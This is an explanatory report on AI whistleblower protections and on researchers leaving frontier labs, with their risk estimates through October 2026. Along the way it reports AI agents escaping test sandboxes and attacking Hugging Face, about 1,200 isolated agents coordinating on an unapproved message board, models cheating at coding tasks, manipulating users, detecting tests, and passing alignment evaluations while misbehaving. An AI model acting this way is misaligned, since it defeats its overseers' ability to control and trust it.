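In 2025 California enacted SB 53, a safety law for frontier AI models. It bars developers of these models from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks to managers or to state or federal authorities, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. That threshold covers an AI takeover but excludes many of the smaller failures that might give early warning of one.

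SB 53 is also limited to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The law doesn't protect people who take their concerns to a newspaper, so Kokotajlo, a forecaster who spoke to The New York Times, might have gained nothing from it.

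No federal law protects AI company employees who warn of dangers that break no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York goes further. In July 2026, a model escaped its test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that risk and reported it to a government body.

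Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to close this gap. The bill would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker who faced retaliation could get their job back and receive twice their lost pay, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

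Even Grassley's bill might do little to protect someone who only wants to publish a p(doom). A 70% chance of catastrophe is substantial, but a forecast about the whole industry is hardly specific. The bill would be more useful to an employee with evidence about a particular model or a skipped safety test, which is also the information outsiders find hardest to get.

### What the contracts explain

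OpenAI's agreement barred criticism of OpenAI, but its wording did not bar forecasts about AI in general. Christiano, for example, estimated a 20% chance that most humans will die within ten years of powerful AI, which doesn't mention the company. He published that estimate in April 2023, less than a month before Hinton's warning and more than a year before OpenAI released its former staff from the agreement. Headlines called him a former OpenAI researcher, but there is no report that the company tried to stop him. Amodei gave his estimate of 10 to 25% later that year, probably while he was under a mutual agreement.

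The agreement barred former staff from giving reasons that reflected badly on OpenAI. Suppose a researcher raised her risk estimate from 20% to 30% because she saw the company rush its safety tests. She could publish the new estimate, but the non-disparagement clause barred her from criticising the tests, and her ordinary duty of confidentiality barred her from describing them. Readers would see her estimate without the firsthand evidence that led her to raise it.

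Saunders may have been in this position. He resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked why. By that summer, after OpenAI had begun to release people from their agreements, he was comparing the company to the Titanic. The timing suggests that the agreement delayed his criticism, though he may have needed a few months to decide what to say.

The exit agreement also can't explain why people kept quiet while they worked at OpenAI, because they hadn't yet signed it and many didn't know about it. The METR employee thought three other pressures did more to suppress criticism of labs. Confidentiality agreements cover anything a person saw inside. Labs can also retaliate informally, for example by collaborating less on research or making life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Fear of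 dismissal is another pressure. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

Some former employees may have kept even a general risk estimate to themselves because of the agreement. An interviewer who hears a high number from a former OpenAI employee will naturally ask what they saw there, and the safest way to avoid the question is to decline the interview. Christiano's case is weak evidence of how common this was, because he was already well known for his views on risk and had published an estimate while he was an employee. Nobody knows how many less prominent people stayed silent. But hundreds of them became freer to speak in May 2024, and the best-known statements from former staff over the next few months were mostly about how OpenAI behaved.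 The main exception was the 70% estimate from Kokotajlo, who had never signed the agreement.

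## Late 2024 to mid-2026: departures without a number and departures without alarm

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, about five months after the company had begun to release former staff from their promises not to criticise it. He and several researchers who spoke up after him warned the public without giving a probability. Some researchers who left still gave numbers. For example, David Duvenaud, a Toronto professor who had led a safety team at Anthropic, put his p(doom) at 85% on the podcast *Doom Debates* in April 2025. But the researchers below each voiced only a sentence or two of concern, about quite different things.

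| Who | Lab | Spoke in | Operative words | What the claim concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | October 2024 | "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" | Readiness of the labs and of society |
| Richard Ngo | OpenAI | November 2024 | "harder for me to trust that my work here would benefit the world" | Trust in the company |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Late 2024 | "our current approach to safety might not be sufficient" | The company's methods, and the loss of her team |
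| Steven Adler | OpenAI | January 2025 | "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today" | Alignment, and the race between labs |
| Nisan Stiennon | OpenAI | January 2026 | "very likely these problems won't be ironed out" | Alignment |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | "a whole series of interconnected crises" | The state of the world, and pressure on people's values |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | February 2026 | "strong incentives to override its own rules" | Advertising and users' data |

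### Brundage on readiness

Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI. In his last job there, he advised its executives and board on what the company and the world needed to do before AGI arrived. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that he had too little time for research he cared about, found the company's limits on publishing too tight, wanted to be less biased, and had already told OpenAI's leaders where the gaps in preparation were.

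He wrote that no frontier lab was ready for AGI and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He used "ready" to mean able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He also said it was a different question whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time.

Two people could both agree with Brundage that nobody is ready for AGI today and still give very different risk estimates, because the risk depends on whether anybody is ready when it arrives. Suppose both see a 50% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives when nobody is ready. One expects AGI in two years and gives an 80% chance that nobody will be ready by then, so her estimate is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The other expects it in 20 years and gives a 10% chance that nobody will be ready, so his estimate is 5%.

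Brundage published the post while he was still an employee, and he thanked Sam Altman for comments on a draft. He didn't have to leave to say that OpenAI wasn't ready, but he may have put it more gently than he would have on his own. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant thought his blogging since then had included a lot of harsh words for OpenAI.

He didn't expect to lose much by leaving. He would no longer see some of the newest work, but he thought public information was enough to justify urgency, and he saw no large gap between the labs' internal models and the publicly available ones. He hoped leaving would make him more credible, because people often dismiss industry claims about rapid progress as hype. His most alarming claim was that dozens of companies would have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most. He didn't say how likely any of those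 systems was to cause a catastrophe.

Fortune (2024) covered his exit alongside that of Suchir Balaji, who had left OpenAI in August. Balaji's complaint was about copyright, but the article presented it as another reason for concern about the company's culture and methods.

### Ngo and Campbell on the company

OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he left, and two colleagues soon left too. Richard Ngo had worked on AI safety since 2018, first at DeepMind and from 2021 at OpenAI. In a farewell message quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he said he had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months", a period that began with the board's failed attempt to fire Altman. Data Center Dynamics adds that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, and that he thought the "making AGI" part of OpenAI's mission was well on track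 but had found it much harder to contribute to making AGI go well.

Ngo was judging whether his work at OpenAI did any good, and a researcher can lose faith in that without revising their risk estimate. He had also made his technical worries public while he worked there, co-writing *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which describes how models trained by present methods might learn to deceive people and seek power.

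In the same LessWrong discussion, Ngo wrote that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a significant factor in his leaving, but bad safety policies were not. He thought it was really hard to know which policies a lab should adopt, and that many of the policies he and other safety researchers had pushed for were mostly for show. He did, however, want better security.

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked with Brundage on policy research, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the question of whether AI might become sentient. After the company dissolved their team, she couldn't see a place there for that kind of work. She asked her colleagues to consider that OpenAI's safety methods might not be enough for the far more powerful systems they expected within the decade.

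TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* presents Campbell's departure as a protest. The article acknowledges that she didn't directly name any problem with OpenAI's safety policies, but infers, partly from her connection with Brundage, that the policies must have fallen short of her standards and those of every other former employee with similar concerns. Her farewell message gives the headline some support, but she left mainly because her team no longer existed.

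### Adler and Stiennon on alignment

Steven Adler led safety work at OpenAI on product launches and possible future systems until he left at the end of 2024. He announced his departure on 27 January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him calling a race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He said no lab had solved alignment, and that the faster labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find a solution in time.

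Few people in the field would have disputed that alignment was unsolved. Hubinger said much the same about superintelligence twenty months later, while he was leading alignment research at Anthropic. Adler's claim about speed is more interesting because people at the labs do disagree about it. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment in any given year. If AGI is ten years away, the chance that they solve it first is:

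1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If a race brings AGI in three years, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Anthropic's founders might reply that the yearly chance isn't fixed, because researchers learn more from models closer to the dangerous kind. That is possible, but the yearly chance would have to triple to about 30% just to make up for the lost time, since 1 − 0.7³ is about 66%.

Adler thought the labs were stuck in a "really bad equilibrium". A lab that slows down to be careful may fall behind others that cut corners, so all of them hurry. He was criticising this shared situation more than OpenAI's behaviour, and he hoped the labs would be candid about the regulation needed to end it.

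The headline on Nolan's article described Adler as accusing the labs of gambling "with humanity". He had described the race as the gamble, but the headline was otherwise reasonable. He was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. When he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would "even make it to that point".

Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, came closest to making a complete argument that the risk is high. Stiennon (2026) answered a question about human resilience for a collection of more than 200 short essays. He thought that if the labs continued on their present course, AI would most likely outperform any human at most economically and strategically important tasks within ten years. Today's models usually try to help the people they work for, but they sometimes cheat at programming tasks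 or manipulate receptive users. He thought it very likely that developers wouldn't fix such problems before AI was involved in every decision on Earth.

He then said that AI systems might overthrow people suddenly, or that people might lose control without noticing and dwindle over a generation. Some governments and companies might also keep control of their own AI but fail to protect anyone from the pollution and wars that other AI caused. He said any of these could lead to extinction, and that the path to survival, "if there is one", probably required international limits on AI that can outthink people.

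Stiennon covers every part of the simple formula given earlier, but readers can't recover a probability from this. If "most likely" means 60 to 80%, "very likely" means 80 to 95%, and "could" means anything from 1 to 90%, the product is between 0.5% and 68%. His tone suggests the upper part of that range.

Stiennon said he based his forecast on research the labs had published, so he wasn't claiming to reveal anything he had seen at OpenAI. To explain how extinction could happen, he referred readers to other people's work, including Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* and an essay by Amodei. Former OpenAI employees read and cite one another, so the number who are worried isn't a count of fully independent opinions.

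### A "wave" in February 2026

Several people left frontier labs in the same week of February 2026, and reporters described a wave of alarmed resignations. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, attracted the most dramatic headlines. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprints his letter to colleagues. He wrote that the world was in peril, "and not just from AI, or bioweapons", and that people's wisdom would have to grow as fast as their power to affect the world. He said he had seen how hard it was to act on one's values, both in himself and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to write and hoped to study poetry.

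Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, so he could have given an informed view of how large that danger was, but his letter doesn't give one. His remark about pressure is a criticism of Anthropic, but he gave no example and said the same of society in general.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits* overstated the departing Anthropic researcher's role. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* attributed his words about peril to researchers from both companies. His post had about a million views within 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026). Manthorpe (2026) pointed out in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, written for Sky News, that many readers thought he was warning that the existential risk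 from AI was rising.

Dylan Scandinaro, another Anthropic researcher, made a much clearer statement about AI risk that month as he left to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. He wrote that the risks included "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and that there was "not much time" for the work ahead. A list limited to protest resignations would not include his statement.

Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned over advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in a New York Times essay that compared OpenAI with Facebook. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she believed people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she worried that advertisers could exploit this, though she didn't object to advertising as such.

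OpenAI promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data. Hitzig believed the company for the time being but expected ad revenue to tempt it to break its rules. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* reports that she proposed either binding independent oversight or a trust with a legal duty to act in users' interests.

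None of this concerns extinction or the alignment of superintelligence. But CNN's article opened with Sharma's warning of peril and then reported Hitzig's view that "the technology" could manipulate users in ways nobody could understand or prevent. Her full sentence, which Gizmodo quotes, was about advertising built on users' conversations. CNN explained her complaint correctly further down, but a reader who stopped after the opening would have thought she was warning about AI in general.

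Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also left that week. At least six other researchers had left in the previous few weeks, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Wu and Ba posted friendly farewells and gave no risk estimate. Ba did predict that no year would matter more than 2026 for "the future of our species" (Tech Brew, 2026), which could be a warning or a boast. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he had reorganised the company and had to part ways with some people.

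Manthorpe concluded that the departures had little in common. He quoted Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher, who thought the wave was partly an illusion because walkouts had become more newsworthy. If 20 researchers leave the labs every month and newspapers start covering five of them instead of one, the public sees a fivefold increase although the number leaving hasn't changed. This adds to the selection described earlier, since editors choose among leavers who have already chosen to speak. Shevlin also thought the increase might be partly real, with arguments over AI causing more worried employees to leave.

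When Brundage left OpenAI, he passed some of his team's projects to a new group that Joshua Achiam was building to keep the company to its mission. OpenAI disbanded that group in early 2026. Achiam decided to leave in July after nearly nine years, according to a summary of a WIRED report in AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). He told staff that no single incident had led to his decision and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the big labs.

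### Yann LeCun after Meta

Yann LeCun thinks the danger of extinction is negligible. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. He then raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs.

He had held the same opinion at Meta. In June 2023 he said it was "just preposterous" that people might stumble into building a superintelligence that escapes their control (Fortune, 2023). In 2024 he put his p(doom) below 0.01%, less than the chance of an asteroid wiping people out. After he left, Axios quoted him as saying that any figure was a wild guess but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is much vaguer than his old figure, and someone who sees a 10% chance of nuclear holocaust could take it to mean 1%, a hundred times 0.01%. But he gave no sign of being more worried than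 before, and in October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried about extinction "at all".

In Forlini's text, the "zero concerns" are about recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their limits. Constantin reads the interview the same way in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026). The headline applied the phrase to human extinction, but it still got the interviewee's opinion right, unlike the headlines about Sharma.

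LeCun still objects to large language models on technical grounds. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accepts that they are superhuman at translation and some coding but says there is "simply not a path" from them to human-level AI. He argues that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has learned from all the text online.

In his talks he often backs this up with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her eyes send her brain two megabytes a second, she has taken in about 115 trillion bytes. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each has been trained on 90 trillion bytes. The comparison has the same weakness as Hinton's count of bits, because most of what a child sees in one second she also saw in the second before. It still shows that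 text is a small part of what people learn from.

AMI Labs is therefore building "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next in their surroundings. A system that can predict the results of its own actions can plan by comparing several actions before taking one. LeCun thinks people and animals do something similar.

Even if he is right about language models, that only means people have more time. He says the models lack abilities such as planning and an understanding of the physical world. A system would need those abilities to take over, and his company is trying to build systems that have them. So his very low estimate has to rest on the separate belief that people will make such systems safe.

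He defended that belief in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. He expects progress to come gradually in many fields, so he thinks no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said present AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. These are large exceptions, because AI research consists mainly of mathematics and software, and recursive self-improvement would need both.

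His confidence in developers has also become harder to defend. In 2023 he said that people were "not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in sandboxes (sealed test environments). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, he told Forlini that the sandboxes had been "leaky and horribly designed" and that many labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He considers such incidents entirely preventable, and he may be right, but his 2023 argument relied on developers preventing them.

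LeCun also said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on a message board nobody had approved.

He blames effective altruism for the fear among so many people at the labs. The movement tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI, and he says its followers in the labs suffer from "paranoia". His explanation is a kind of selection, in which people who are already worried join the labs. Brundage had expected a similar dismissal in 2024, and wrote that he had many connections to the movement but had also criticised it and didn't consider himself a member.

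LeCun's account may explain who joins safety teams, but it doesn't show whether their arguments are wrong. He also has a financial interest, since investors have more reason to back AMI Labs if language models are a dead end.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics research team until the company forced them out. Gebru left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. Google said she resigned, but she said it fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Their paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned that large models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from their training data, and produce fluent text without understanding it.

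In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors replied that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harms AI companies were already causing. They named the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

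They thought the whole question of p(doom) served the companies, because it makes AI products seem more powerful than they are and lets the companies talk about the future instead of their present conduct. They weren't offering a lower estimate than other leavers. LeCun thinks such talk hurts the companies. He told Forlini that when Altman and Amodei say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

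Even if the risk of extinction is high, Gebru and Mitchell could be right that talk of it crowds out other complaints. The two kinds of concern don't always compete, since Sharma's team at Anthropic worked on both bioterrorism and chatbots that flatter their users. But the coverage of Hitzig's resignation is a small example of what Gebru and Mitchell had warned about. She had made a specific complaint about a product that people were already using, and it reached many readers as one more part of a story about a world in peril.

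## September and October 2026: new departures, and staff who agreed with them

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons that evening in a series of posts on X. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the posts had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's posts in 2024 and about a million for Sharma's in February. Coxon was 27 and little known. Within two days, three safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic had publicly agreed with him.

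Coxon had spent three years researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His work helped make models more capable. Unlike Leike, Saunders or Sharma, he hadn't belonged to a safety team.

### What Coxon claimed

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprinted the posts in full the same evening. Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He was describing what other people believe, and "could" fits almost any probability. He didn't give a number or say how many of his colleagues believed it.

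He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he thought, many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", while he heard "the same people express fear privately". He was accusing people who had stayed of partly concealing their views, but he named nobody, and outsiders can't check private conversations.

The executives' public statements only partly fit his claim. The Washington Times (2026) collected some recent examples. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written the week before that nobody was ready for what would follow if machine intelligence kept rising so fast. Altman had said that dealing with the risks "could go very wrong". Amodei's 25% estimate, given a year earlier, covered a range of outcomes including misuse, severe job disruption and loss of control. All three had expressed worry openly, but "could go very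 wrong" is much milder than saying that everyone might be dead in about four years, so they may still have been softening what they thought.

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but thought that no one else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. His remark about OpenAI is in some tension with his sentence about what AI's builders earnestly believe. Both could be true, since people can agree that a disaster is possible and rarely think about it, but the sentence about builders is probably truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI.

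Many of Coxon's colleagues in the industry had begun to use words like "endgame" for the approach to AI that improves itself. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He thought a company should try to "speedrun alignment", or rush to solve it, only if it was extraordinarily confident that no better course existed. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

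His argument is about who has to prove what, and it can divide people who agree about the risk. Suppose a careful lab believes that racing leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe. It could hold back instead and press its rivals to slow down. If they agree, the chance falls to 5%. If they refuse, less careful companies take the lead and the chance rises to 40%. Where p is the probability that the rivals agree, holding back is the safer choice when:

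5p + 40(1 − p) < 30

This holds if p is above about 29%. If two researchers accept the same risk figures, but one puts p at 20% and the other at 50%, the first should want the lab to race and the second should want it to stop.

Coxon was fairly hopeful about p. He thought that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more viable. He was less hopeful about other countries, and said that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Days later Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*), though saying this is much easier than being the first company to slow down.

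### Four months at Anthropic

Reports disagree about when Coxon joined Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) gives July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Coxon said he had been there for just four months, which means since about May. He also said that employees' shares start to vest after six months and that he had left two months too early. May is therefore the more likely date, since a July start would have left him about four months short of vesting.

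None of his Anthropic shares had vested when he resigned, so he gave up the chance to earn them by staying another two months. He still held equity in OpenAI.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he was afraid that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". So when he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he seems to have meant that joining the race was irresponsible in itself.

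Coxon said he had reached his breaking point because the pressure to win was growing while the models were getting harder to monitor. Models now detect when somebody is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This weakens the tests, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently elsewhere. He also told Wired that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had helped spur him to speak out.

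These developments are recent, so he may well have become more worried during 2026. But he doesn't seem to have published a risk estimate while he worked at either lab, and without one nobody can tell how much his view changed.

### Whose 10%?

Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied to him within hours that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, a figure that many readers associated with Coxon.

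Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credited Hubinger correctly in the text but gave the number to Coxon in the headline. The headline also turned "more than 10%" into "10%", and it replaced Hubinger's ten years with Coxon's "end of the decade". The last change matters most. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the part that fell before the end of 2030 would be:

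1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 4.4%

Hubinger's 10% was a minimum, and the risk need not be spread evenly over time, but the headline made his estimate look more than twice as alarming. The Irish Times column *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also combined the 10% figure with the 2030 date, and its summary put the odds that humans would still exist by then at "almost 90 per cent".

TechSpot correctly attributed the 10% to a colleague but credited Coxon with the observation that senior employees are more concerned. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, had made that observation. In both cases a journalist attributed a statement by someone who had stayed to the man who had left. Readers who rely on such reports will think that leavers and stayers disagree more than they do.

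Reporters also made Hubinger's statement about alignment sound stronger. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Chen quoted him without the "yet". The Next Web reported him as saying that the company was not on a path to finding a plan, which is much more definite than "not clearly on track".

### The staff who agreed

Hubinger wrote in a further post, quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, that he thought the risk from present models was low. He worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Nearly all of his 10% estimate therefore concerns future systems.

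Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, a 40% chance that it is unaligned if it does, and a 50% chance that an unaligned superintelligence kills everyone in that time. Multiplying these, as in the formula from the start, gives 12%. Hubinger didn't give his components, but a person can reach his total while still thinking alignment is more likely to succeed than fail.

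Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said he was writing in a personal capacity. In posts quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years. He said companies keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said researchers have no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

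Nolan reports a more hopeful view from executives at both companies, who say that more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time, though the consequences can be more severe when they don't. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does five times as much harm each time, the expected harm is still two and a half times as large.

Marks also wrote, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." His remark is some evidence against the simple idea that worried people tend to leave, since one would then expect those who stayed long enough to become senior to be calmer. But it is only one person's impression, and Anthropic's most senior people include the founders, who started the company partly because they were worried. A lab with a different history might not show the same pattern.

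The replies bear more directly on whether lab staff conceal their views. Three researchers still paid by Anthropic confirmed, in their own names, Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone, and Hubinger added a number and a time period. If fear of their employer were keeping lab staff quiet, the gravest warnings should instead come from people who have just left. Hubinger's disagreement with Coxon was about the company, which Hubinger believed was "trying its best" and Coxon thought was gambling with people's lives.

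Three people are too few to show what staff in general believe, however. All of them do safety research, and they work for a lab whose founders have talked about these dangers since it began. They also spoke after Coxon had, when it was easier to do so. Employees who disagreed with him had little reason to contradict their colleagues during such a heated controversy. No one from OpenAI joined in as prominently, although many of its staff had signed an industry-wide letter in July asking for ways to slow AI down.

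Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically about this happening because people lost control of AI. A catastrophe with one specific cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause, so the difference shows how much such answers depend on wording. Hubinger's figure is more alarming than the survey's 10%, which had no ten-year limit.

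### Robinson's essay, and "50% chance we all die"

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. *OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) reports that he had led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its products.

David Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) quotes his essay, in which he described "perpetual sprints" and wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He thought new laws wouldn't be enough because Silicon Valley's attitudes also had to change. According to a news headline shared in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026), he called for precautions like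 those taken with nuclear technology.

Robinson argued that OpenAI had worked by trial and error, and that its failures were growing as its systems became more capable. Trial and error is a good method only as long as people can recover from each error. He took the Hugging Face attack as typical of the industry and called such an environment "no place to grow artificial minds that could be smarter than we are".

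He gave no probability in these remarks. His job was to describe OpenAI's safety work to the public, so he was better placed than most to judge how careful the company was, but he couldn't have learned much about superintelligence from that job.

The headline of Milmo's article combined Robinson's resignation with a warning of a "50% chance we all die" from another expert, Geoffrey Irving, who had published an essay in TIME the same day. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and is now at Resolution, a safety research company. He had left the frontier labs for the government institute well before autumn 2026, so his warning wasn't part of a new resignation.

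The description printed with *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) confirms that Irving believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because people develop AI smarter than themselves. He added that "our actions over the next two to 10 years will determine the outcome". That period covers the actions, and the deaths might come later.

Irving said he wasn't claiming precision, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). He wanted to draw attention to basic disagreements about AI that he thinks nobody will settle until it is too late to change course. An estimate near 50% can express this kind of doubt. For example, someone who thinks the pessimists' estimate of 95% and the optimists' estimate of 5% are equally likely to be right will average them to 50%, even if they find nothing in between plausible.

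He listed four skills that a superintelligent system would need to kill everyone:

- hacking, so that it could take over computers and move between them;
- persuasion, so that it could get people to act for it;
- concealing its thoughts, which he said the newest models increasingly do;
- planning and coordination among many agents.

He argued that companies deliberately train their models to do things very close to these, and he wanted them to pause now. The list makes it easier to see how AI might kill people, but a system would also need a reason to do so. Irving accepts that the outcome depends on AI's motives and on what people do. He also thinks alignment is solvable but progress on it is too slow. In this he resembles Kokotajlo, whose high estimate has more to do with a lack of time than with a belief that the problem is impossible.

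### The hearing in New York

Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, testified before the New York City Council on 5 October, as did Coxon and Kokotajlo. The council was sitting as a committee of all 51 members, for the first time since 2022, to consider ten bills on AI. Coxon came voluntarily and in person, while the other two testified remotely under subpoena, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026).

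Coxon now gave his own estimate, that it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" if the industry carried on as it was. He also said that "it could end in human extinction". That is a probability above 50% for losing control, with no deadline, and he still gave no number for extinction. In September he had reported other people's beliefs about a different event, so the two statements don't show that he had become more worried.

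In testimony quoted in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), he said that near the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to "automate" himself. He said AI wrote most of the code at the labs, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". This is firsthand evidence about recursive self-improvement. If a misaligned system helped build its successor, careful review of the code it wrote would be one of the best chances to notice.

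Kokotajlo said the companies were already bad at noticing misalignment and would soon get worse. He called the field "more like psychology than engineering", because developers train their systems rather than design them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", he said, and OpenAI took days to find out what they were doing. A safety fix might therefore turn out to be "duct tape that will fall off later". His argument is a reason not to be reassured by good test results, though it can't show how often a model that passes is misaligned.

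Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". He had left over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which he said had no restrictions on killer robots or mass spying. He told the council that he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures, and that Google signed while two policy executives were still considering them.

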